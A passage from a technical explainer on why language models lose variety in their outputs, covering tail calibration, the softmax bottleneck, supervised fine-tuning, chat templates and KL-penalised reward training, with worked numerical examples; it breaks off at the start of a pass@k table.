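The error was mostly negative, meaning the models gave the sentences too little probability, and it was larger for rarer sentences. Any imperfect model underestimates on average, because the average error over sentences from the language equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Length may also explain part of the pattern, since longer sentences tend to be rarer and have more tokens on which errors can build up.

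The models gave the missing probability to ill-formed sentences rather than to common ones. LeBrun and colleagues made the ill-formed sentences by altering real ones. After about five passes through the training set, a model's probabilities for the sentences in it were almost exactly right, however rare the sentence, but its probabilities for new sentences stayed too low. The models had learned their training examples but had not fully learned which other sentences belonged to the language. Training on more sentences reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

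These models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the error says little about models in use today. Later work has tested larger models on real text, though with different measures. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared two averages:

entropy = average of −log(probability) over tokens the model generates

log loss = average of −log(probability) over tokens people wrote

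In base models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the entropy of generated text was too high, meaning that the text was less predictable to the model than human text is. The gap widened as the text got longer, which Cao and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. Once a model has sampled an odd token, it continues from a context unlike those in its training text, which makes further odd tokens more likely.

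They also offer an explanation of why size helps so little. Suppose that the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1 / r^α, so that a larger α means a thinner tail. After m tokens of training text, the chance of generating a token that the model has seen only once is roughly:

chance = C × m^(1/α − 1)

Here C is a constant. For computer code, α was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3, so making the chance ten times smaller would take 1,000 times as much text. For stories, α was about 1.1 and the exponent −0.10, so it would take ten billion times as much. New rare tokens keep turning up almost as fast as the model learns the old ones. The same scarcity may apply to ideas and to rare facts, and models often guess about rare facts.

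The measurements fit this account fairly well. Cao and colleagues plotted the gap against model size and found an exponent of about −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code. Newer model families improved somewhat faster, with an exponent of about −0.13 for text, perhaps because their developers had added a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied data. The link between the tail and the rate of improvement is still tentative because it rests on only three datasets.

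High entropy is consistent with LeBrun and colleagues' finding that models give ill-formed text too much probability, but it does not show whether rare, well-formed sentences get too little. Izzo's study comes closer to showing this, because the Pythia models' training text is public and one can count exactly what followed each context. Izzo compared a model's probabilities with the frequencies from these counts using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 if the two match and 1 if they have no tokens in common. For a fifth of the contexts in the sample, the distance was below 0.006. Larger models generally matched the frequencies better, but even the 12-billion-parameter model had large gaps for many contexts.

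A model's probabilities should not always match the counts in its training text. Most long contexts occur there only once, so copying the counts would mean giving a probability of 1 to the single token that happened to follow. A useful model has to spread its probability over more tokens. Izzo therefore sampled many contexts that occur repeatedly, for which the counts are a better guide. Models still did surprisingly poorly on frequent contexts with a wide range of continuations, where a skew is most likely to hide acceptable alternatives.

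Chance does not seem to be the main reason larger models differ from their training text. Izzo compared models of the same size that had trained on the same text, but from different random starting points and with the text in a different order. At the larger sizes, the models resembled one another more than they resembled the text. Something in their design or training apparently makes them depart from the text in the same ways.

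### The softmax bottleneck

One candidate is the output layer, which turns the model's hidden state, a list of D numbers summarizing the context, into a score for every token. The layer stores a list of D numbers for each token, called its embedding. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. D is usually much smaller than V, the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In one experiment in *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), D was 4,096 and V was 49,152.

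Now imagine a table of scores with a row for every context and a column for every token. If H contains the hidden states and W the embeddings, the table is a matrix product:

scores = H × Wᵀ

The rank of a table is the largest number of rows you can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Because every score comes from D numbers, the table's rank is at most D, even with billions of rows. To get log probabilities, the softmax subtracts the same number from every score in a row, which raises the rank by at most 1. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that if the true log probabilities of a language have a rank above D + 1, the model must be wrong in at least one context, however long it is trained.

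An example with four words and two-dimensional embeddings shows how the limit can block a particular answer. Suppose the embeddings form a square, a simple parallelogram: "man" is (0, 0), "king" is (0, 1), "woman" is (1, 0) and "queen" is (1, 1). The prompt describes two portraits, one of a king and one of a woman, and ends with "The older portrait shows the". "King" and "woman" should be about equally likely, and the other two words should be unlikely.

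If the hidden state is (a, b), the scores are 0 for "man", b for "king", a for "woman" and a + b for "queen". "King" and "woman" both score higher than "man" only if a and b are positive, but then "queen" scores higher than either. With a and b equal to 2, softmax gives probabilities of about 77.6% for "queen", 10.5% each for "king" and "woman", and 1.4% for "man".

| Word | Embedding | Score | Probability |
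|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.01 |
| king | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.10 |
| woman | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.10 |
| queen | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.78 |

The same holds for any parallelogram. The scores of two opposite corners add up to the same total as the scores of the other two, so the probabilities obey this rule:

p(king) × p(woman) = p(man) × p(queen)

Words at opposite corners therefore cannot be the two most likely. If "king" and "woman" have equal probabilities, neither can have more than 0.25. According to Godey and Artzi's summary, Chang and McCallum (2022) argued more generally that one hidden state cannot be close to the embeddings of several very different words at once. This would make it hard for a model to split its probability between two unrelated continuations.

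A third dimension solves the problem in this example. If "king" and "woman" have a 1 in the new position and the other words have a 0, the hidden state (0, 0, 3) gives "king" and "woman" a probability of about 0.48 each. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so training can usually move words out of an awkward arrangement.

A token also can't get the highest score if its embedding is an average of other tokens' embeddings, because its score is then the same average of their scores. According to Godey and Artzi's review, earlier tests found that language models rarely have failures of this general kind, in which no hidden state can put the tokens in a certain order.

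The limit is also provably mild for the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi show that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in any context the right probability, to any desired precision. If the tokens' embeddings are arranged around a circle, a hidden state that points towards one of them gives that token the highest score, and a longer hidden state gives it a higher probability. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this kind of result to the top m tokens. Even an output layer with random embeddings can give those tokens accurate probabilities for fairly large m. The parallelogram does not contradict this, because random embeddings in many dimensions almost never form one.

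These results allow more error in the tail than at the top. Even so, the width of current models seems enough for most purposes. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports attaching output layers of different ranks to large pretrained models. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. The limit may therefore hurt small, narrow models but probably has little effect on wider ones.

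Izzo tested the limit on counts from the Pythia training text. For about 84,000 contexts, Izzo looked for the scores that best fit the counts, with the only restriction being that the table of scores had rank 2,560. These scores matched the counts far better than any trained Pythia model did, including those with more dimensions. A larger set might be harder to fit. For these contexts, though, the output layer could have represented the proportions in the text, but the models had not learned to use it that way.

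### The lost training signal

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does most of its harm during training. After each prediction, the training program computes an error for every token in the vocabulary. The error is the predicted probability minus 1 for the token that came next, and the predicted probability for every other token. To adjust the rest of the model, the program passes these errors backwards through the output layer, which, with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, reduces 49,152 numbers to D. Any pattern of errors that cancels out in this step has no effect on the earlier layers.

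To measure how much of the signal cancels, Godey and Artzi ran several model families, including Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, on 10,000 web documents. The part of the signal that never reached the earlier layers had 95 to 99% of the length of the whole, and the part that did reach them had about 14 to 31%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because the two parts are at right angles, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem.

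The surviving part of the signal was also noisier. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it still pushed up the probability of the correct token, but a larger share of it went to low-probability tokens as random variation. In principle, this could make the probabilities of rare tokens less accurate.

The loss matters only if it slows learning, since the earlier layers could not have acted on the missing part at that step. To test this, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with the same main network of about two billion parameters, varying only the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens to reach the level that the lowest-rank model reached after 11 billion, so it learned about 16 times faster. However, a rank of 32 also restricts which distributions a model can represent, so this comparison mixes the two explanations. Comparing ranks 2,048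 and 4,096 is a better test, because both are well above 1,000. This increase in rank raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points, a much smaller effect.

A second experiment separates the explanations better. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol, and proved that a model with two dimensions could in principle learn it perfectly. They trained models with 576 dimensions on 41 million tokens of it. A trained model repeated the starting symbol correctly when the language had 16,384 symbols but produced a jumble when it had 131,072, and no learning rate they tried fixed this. Each symbol also appeared less often in larger vocabularies, but even in the largest it appeared about 300 times, which should be plenty for such a simple rule.

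Several simple remedies, such as rewarding the output layer for preserving more of the signal, only slowed training. Godey and Artzi (October 2026) got better results in *Copy-Paste Language Models* by adding a second output layer that can point to an earlier token in the context and copy it. This gives the training signal another way into the model. With this layer, models with up to 1.7 billion parameters reached the final performance of ordinary models 1.25 to 2 times faster.

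Copying alone could account for much of this gain, since about 60% of the tokens in a popular training set appear earlier in the same context. But the models also became better at predicting tokens they did not copy, which supports the idea that more of the training signal was getting through. These experiments measured learning speed and average accuracy, so they don't show whether the output layer makes uncommon arguments or explanations rarer than they are in the training text.

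## How fine-tuning on example answers narrows the range

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but on far less text. For each token of an example answer, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the example's token)

The loss is lowest when the next token of the example answer has a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for any alternative, however good. Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a bird, and a base model gives "robin" a probability of 0.4, "owl" 0.3, "heron" 0.2 and "kiwi" 0.1. The example answer is "robin". If one training step raises the score of "robin" by 0.6 and lowers each other score by that bird's own probability, the new probabilities are about 0.60, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.08. "Owl" has lost more than a third of its probability, although it was also a good answer.

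As in pretraining, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model matches the proportions in its examples, so minimizing it preserves variety when the examples are varied. But fine-tuning sets rarely repeat a prompt, so a model has to learn the range of acceptable answers from similar prompts. If the answers to those prompts mostly repeat the same few ideas, the model's answers will too.

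Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, describe this by splitting a model's distribution into two parts:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over ideas of P(idea | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, idea)

Developers mostly want fine-tuning to improve how well a model writes stories. Training on complete answers also changes what the stories are about, so a model may tell fewer stories about lighthouse keepers if the example stories are about something else.

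Springer and colleagues had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other features, and the researchers measured variety as the average entropy of these labels. The better a model fitted the fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories were, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. Among the released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, variety increased with size for base models but decreased with size for assistants. This may be because larger models can fit narrow data more closely. However, the released assistants had also gone through preference training, so fine-tuning on example answers is probably not the only cause.

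In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) isolated the effect of SFT by training six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. On short open-ended prompts, the average overlap in wording between a model's answers rose from 16 to 44 on a 100-point scale, while judged quality rose from 3.6 to 4.1 out of 5. Overlap also rose on short stories for every model except Qwen3-8B, which had already been through assistant training.

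Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the narrowing to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning set and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. To test the first cause, they gave less weight to tokens that the model already predicted well, and the overlap on short prompts fell from 44 to 28. The drop fits their explanation, but the same change also makes training push a likely token's probability less strongly towards 1, so the result does not show that neglect of rare patterns caused the narrowing.

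### Answers from other models

Developers often fine-tune a model, called the student, on answers from another model, called the teacher. Most teachers have themselves been fine-tuned, so their answers are already narrow, and a student that copies them perfectly will be just as narrow.

Adding a second teacher widens the student's range only if it answers differently from the first. Suppose each teacher's answers to a prompt have an effective number of three. A student that copies both equally can reach an effective number of six, the maximum, only if the teachers never give the same answer. If the teachers have identical answer distributions, the student's effective number is still three.

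In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared sources of example answers. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 assistants on answers that the model itself, a mix of similarly sized models, or people had written to the same questions. They then measured how predictable the fine-tuned models' outputs were to the original Llama, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the original model predicted every token with certainty.

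| Source of the fine-tuning answers | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| The model itself | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Several models of similar size | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

This order is consistent with the idea that models trained on less varied answers produce less varied answers themselves, but perplexity under the original model also rises when outputs are unfamiliar to it without being more varied. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 1.27 after training only on answers from the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. Better evidence is that the models predicted new human answers more accurately after training on answers from several teachers than from one.

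### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues covers 13 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, from pretraining to finished assistant: the base model, three successive stages of a "Think" line that reasons before answering, three of an "Instruct" line that answers directly, and six "RL-Zero" models. The developers made the RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

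The SFT data for the Think line consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line used about 2.2 million examples, with the reasoning removed, from a broader range of sources that included several GPT models.

Karouzos and colleagues compared each model's 16 final answers per prompt, after removing the reasoning, on 15 tasks including summarising, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance between answers at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

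| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety during SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct line lost more of its variety during DPO, especially on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where SFT removed 8% and DPO another 48%. Both lines ended at about the same level, so broader SFT data seems to have mostly delayed the loss rather than prevented it.

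The 38% figure is easy to misread because the Instruct line did not start from the base model. Its developers started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62%, so the Instruct SFT stage restored 24 percentage points. This is encouraging for broad data, but the two lines are hard to compare because they differ in starting point, kind of examples and number of teachers, any of which could have affected the result. The study also covers only one model family at one fairly small size.

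The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety, partly because they changed so little, although rewards can also sharpen a distribution by reinforcing answers that were already likely. They improved much less than the finished assistants. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, they answered 50 to 61% correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred those of both finished assistants 97% of the time.

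### Wording and meaning

The losses in the table are in variety of meaning. Variety in wording often held steady or rose, as in the Think model's stories. On PRISM, a collection of questions about values and contested topics, the adjusted distinct-n score rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.74 for the finished Think model, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09.

Some of the rise in wording scores may come from repetition within the base model's individual answers. Distinct-n pools all the answers to a prompt, so a base model that repeats itself scores low even if its answers differ from one another. Klypa and Cherednichenko instead compared answers with each other and found that their wording became more alike after SFT.

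Stories can also converge in ways that neither kind of score detects. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that fine-tuned models wrote stories with similar emotional arcs and types of opening, even after training designed to preserve diversity.

### Switching off the reasoning

A model that reasons before answering might give similar answers because its reasoning leads to similar conclusions each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, which made the Think models answer immediately. They conclude that this did not restore variety on any task, and their figures support that conclusion for 12 of the 15 tasks. On those 12 tasks, the finished model's mean embedding distance averaged 0.12 with or without reasoning.

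The three summarising tasks are exceptions. The distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 for Reddit posts, from 0.09 to 0.22 for longer news summaries, and from 0.09 to 0.17 for one-sentence news summaries. The summaries also got worse. For Reddit posts, a model judge preferred the Think model's summary to a human one 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it. Much of the added variety may therefore have come from bad summaries.

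### Removing errors and losing good answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which nobody would want back. On six tasks with automatic checks, Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in mean embedding distance remained among correct answers:

share due to narrowing = fall in distance among correct answers / fall in distance among all answers

This share was an estimated 38% on MBPP, a programming test, 57 to 64% on the mathematics tasks, and 83% on IFEval, the test of formatting instructions. Most of the variety lost on MBPP therefore came from programs that did not work.

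A simple calculation from the published distances for the finished Think model gives higher shares, about 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP, possibly because the paper averages over models or prompts differently. IFEval has the larger share either way, but it is unclear how much of the loss on MBPP was harmless. Prompts count only if a model answered them correctly at least twice, so the base model's figures probably rest on fewer and easier problems.

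Even when every example answer is correct, the narrowing weakens a common way to improve accuracy, which is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. With 16 samples, this method raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model had less room to improve, but its samples were also so alike that they tended to share the same mistakes.

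### Earlier attributions

Researchers disagreed about which stage was responsible long before the Olmo 3 study. An online post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, described very confident, repetitive answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and speculated about a link to RLHF. Researchers at the AI company Conjecture then tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, they reported that the effect was stronger in text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning instead.

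In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) trained models through each stage themselves so that they could measure its effect. They measured the spread of next-token probability separately from the variety of complete outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. According to Klypa and Cherednichenko, this work mainly used small Pythia models. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as evidence that the reward stage narrows creative writing, and cite Peeperkorn and colleagues as finding that storytelling variety falls most steeply at DPO.

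In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of diversity on reasoning tasks to SFT. As SFT progressed, their models solved more problems on the first try but fewer within several tries, because probability concentrated on a single line of reasoning. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse this. In Olmo 3, by contrast, the share of geometry problems solved at least once in 16 tries rose from 50% for the base model to 60% for the finished Think model. The results may be compatible, since Dang and colleagues describe a decline during fine-tuning, while the Olmo 3 figures compare the base model with the finished one.

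The Olmo 3 results could reconcile some of these findings. How much variety a training stage removes depends partly on how much the earlier stages left, so studies of DPO will find a larger effect when the SFT data was broader.

### Chat templates

The prompt's format can also narrow the range of a model's answers without any change to the model. Chat programs wrap each request in a template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Fine-tuning examples normally use the same template.

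In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) asked a model for 1,024 random news headlines with and without its template. The headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but covered sport, health, politics and other subjects without it. Across five models and nine tasks, answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one story task, removing the template doubled the mean embedding distance from 0.19 to 0.38 for a Llama 3 model and raised it from 0.39 to 0.56 for a Tülu 3 model. The Tülu 3 model had been through SFT but not preference training, so the effect does not depend on preference training.

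Yun and colleagues then tested altered versions of the template. Replacing its markers with meaningless ones restored only a little variety, as did using plain labels such as "user" and "assistant". Answers varied most when the prompt contained only the instruction. The template also lowered the entropy of the next-token distribution in the first steps of an answer, which fixed the answer's direction sooner.

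One likely explanation is that the markers come before nearly every fine-tuning answer but are rare in web text. A model can then learn to produce the narrow range of answers when the markers are present, and keep more of its earlier range for other prompts. If so, Karouzos and colleagues go too far in concluding that variety lost in training cannot be recovered when a model generates text. Their test removed the reasoning, whereas Yun and colleagues got more varied answers from the same weights by removing the template. Removing the template also lowers quality, so how much useful variety prompts can restore remains unclear. In a small Llama model that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, accuracy fell from 39% to 24% on GSM8K and from 31% to 16% on IFEval.

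Some of that drop comes from using a format the model did not see in fine-tuning. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on the same examples without a template, its answers were more varied than the templated model's on eight of the nine tasks. It scored 44% on GSM8K and 31% on IFEval, but did slightly worse on HumanEval, at 13% against 16%.

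## How training on rewards favours answers that were already likely

Supervised fine-tuning uses answers that people or other models wrote, while in training on rewards, the model learns from scores on answers it generates itself. Reward training can only reinforce an answer that the model samples, which favours answers that were already common.

Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the version of the model from before this stage. The penalty helps to keep the text coherent and makes it harder for the model to exploit mistakes in the scores. Training then maximises:

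objective = average reward − β × KL(model, reference model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(P(answer) / P_ref(answer)) over the model's own answers. P_ref(answer) is the answer's probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

One can work out exactly which distribution maximises this objective. Let R be an answer's reward, and define:

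P*(answer) = P_ref(answer) × exp(R(answer) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R = β × log(P* / P_ref) + β × log Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into:

objective = β × log Z − β × KL(model, P*)

The first term is fixed. The second is zero if the model's distribution is P* and negative otherwise, so P* is the optimum. Perfect training would multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(reward / β) and rescale. The formula also applies to DPO, because the DPO loss is derived from it.

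Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a bird, and the reference model gives "robin" a probability of 0.4, "owl" 0.2, "kiwi" 0.1 and the wrong answer "bat" 0.3. Each bird name gets a reward of 1, and "bat" gets 0. With β at 0.1, each bird name's probability is multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000, before rescaling. "Bat" almost disappears, and "robin", "owl" and "kiwi" end up at about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. "Kiwi" is more likely than before, but "robin" is still four times as likely as "kiwi".

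### Equal and unequal rewards

Z cancels when one compares two answers:

P*(A) / P*(B) = P_ref(A) / P_ref(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B)) / β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to examine what perfect training would produce. If two answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their ratio stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In RLVR, correct answers usually all earn the same reward, so a correct solution that was a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer, even if the penalty is weakened.

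Some researchers have tried to preserve variety by swapping the two distributions in the KL penalty. The optimum is then β × P_ref / (Λ − R), where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward. Answers with equal rewards again keep their original probability ratio, so the swap does not make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones either.

"Collapse" is a strong word when correct answers earn equal rewards, since the optimum only preserves the existing skew between them and makes each one more common. When rewards are unequal, however, a scoring difference that few people would notice could effectively remove an answer. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43.

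A rare answer can also win if its reward is higher. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of about −4.05 under the reference model, while a rarer answer has a reward of 1 and a log probability of about −5.95. The common answer starts out 6.7 times as likely. The two become equally likely when the reward gap divided by β cancels this head start:

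β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

The simulation switched from the common answer to the rare one between β values of 0.15 and 0.10, as the formula predicts. The table gives the ratios at the optimum.

| β | More likely answer | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Common, reward 0.75 | 4.1 |
| 0.15 | Common, reward 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 0.132 | Neither | 1 |
| 0.10 | Rare, reward 1 | 1.8 |
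| 0.01 | Rare, reward 1 | about 11 billion |

The two answers' probabilities stay within a factor of two of each other only for β between about 0.10 and 0.21. Outside that range the model mostly gives one answer, although both are good. In practice a developer has thousands of prompts, each with its own gaps in reward and probability, so no single β can balance every pair of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards instead.

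### Typicality bias

In preference training, small differences in reward may consistently help common answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They base this on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful. Their model of the reward is:

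reward = true quality + α × log P_ref(answer)

The logarithm of the base model's probability stands in for how typical a text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Dividing the second term by β and taking the exponential gives P_ref to the power of α/β. The optimum already contains one factor of P_ref, so the powers add up:

P*(answer) is proportional to P_ref(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

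With no bias (α = 0), the exponent is 1 and equally good answers keep the probability ratio they had before training. Any positive α shifts the ratio further towards the answer that was already more likely, much as lowering the temperature would. The effect is largest when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories, because typicality then determines which ones are favoured.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs where both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness score, they checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Both p-values were below 10^-14, so these results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

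For example, if α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If one of two equally good answers was twice as likely as the other before training, this bias would make it about 100 times as likely (2^6.7). With a β of 1, it would be only about three times as likely.

The hundredfold figure is probably too high for long answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for an answer of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). For two 100-token answers, a twofold difference in probability would then grow only to about 2.08. Both versions give the same result for one-token answers, so the bias could strongly affect a choice of name or number but have little effect on the exact wording of an essay. The calculation also assumes α and β refer to the same reward scale, which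 may not be true of a real reward model.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more typical one may also be clearer or better organised, which would give raters good reason to find it more helpful. Typical answers get higher ratings in this test than less typical answers that are equally correct, but better quality may explain part of that advantage.

### Disagreement over the KL penalty

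Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents collapse. It does in the sense that the optimum multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so any answer the reference model could produce keeps a probability above zero. But an answer that is 10^43 times rarer than another would never come up in practice.

In most experiments, the penalty preserves some variety but reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model to find routes through a random network of 100 points. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training routes, but the number of different correct routes it gave in 100 tries kept falling until it gave only one for each pair of points. With a penalty, it kept giving many different routes but made more mistakes, and a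 stronger penalty increased both effects.

Wang and colleagues call the penalty double-edged. It prevents a valid next step that has a low probability under the base model from becoming extremely rare, but also from becoming very common. The penalty is therefore most useful when the base model is already fairly good, which may explain why some studies find that it helps and others find that it hinders training.

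The abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes mode collapse to the objective itself, regardless of the optimisation algorithm. This cannot explain every case of collapse, because many RLVR runs have no KL penalty. Without that penalty, and with equal rewards for all correct answers, a model that always answers "robin" when asked to name a bird scores the same on the objective as one that names each bird equally often. Any narrowing among correct answers must then come from the training process rather than the objective.

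### The feedback loop in expected-reward training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising the average reward drives answers apart even if their rewards are equal. They analyse a simplified model that has one score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. Each training step then changes the scores in proportion to:

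change in score = probability × advantage

The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes by the difference between their updates. In the bird example, the average reward is 0.7, so every bird has an advantage of 0.3. The updates are 0.12 for "robin", 0.06 for "owl" and 0.03 for "kiwi". "Robin" gains most because it was already the most likely answer, and its larger probability then leads to a larger update at the next step.

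The table compares the KL-penalised optimum with the result of applying these updates in very small steps, without a penalty, until only 1% of answers are wrong.

| Answer | Reference model | Optimum with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | Expected-reward updates, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| owl | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| kiwi | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| bat | 0.30 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |

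"Robin" was four times as likely as "kiwi" before training and is now about 17 times as likely. "Owl" and "kiwi" have both become rarer, although they are correct answers.

With equal rewards, the loop weakens as wrong answers disappear, because every advantage shrinks towards zero. The ratio keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Unequal rewards keep driving the answers' probabilities apart for longer.

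Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of any KL penalty, but this can only be true of the part of the update that comes from the reward. With exact updates and a penalty, the model would settle at the optimum in the third column. It is easier to defend their milder claim that the penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse without removing its source, so developers have to tune it carefully. They propose dividing each answer's reward by its probability instead.

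Chance can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, every correct route earned a reward of 1, with no average subtracted. Once all the routes were correct, the updates cancelled out on average, but each one still reinforced the route just sampled. These random changes add up, and a route that has become rare is seldom sampled and reinforced again. Wang and colleagues proved that the expected distance from an even spread over valid steps never falls during this phase. Methods that subtract the average reward would largely avoid this drift, because they make no update when every sampled answer is correct.

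### Rare correct answers in small samples

A common RLVR method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt, often 8 or 16. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, all the differences are zero and the model learns almost nothing from that prompt.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that training on rewards can make models lose rare correct answers. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight sampled answers contains no correct one in 92% of cases. At a success rate of 0.2%, the figure is 98%. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same network and make its answers more uniform, so the model may stop producing the rare solution before training has reinforced it often enough.

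The exact KL-penalised optimum would make rare correct answers much more likely. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time would come to solve it 99.6% of the time. If training instead makes the model less likely to solve such a problem, something in the sampling or the updates must be keeping it from reaching the optimum.

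### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers look for such losses by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. For a problem with success probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

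Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for a base model with 32 billion parameters than for its trained version.

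Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found similar reversals in a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by this model on two tests, and by a general model of the same size that Zhou tested on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. All the training used GRPO.

| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
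|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
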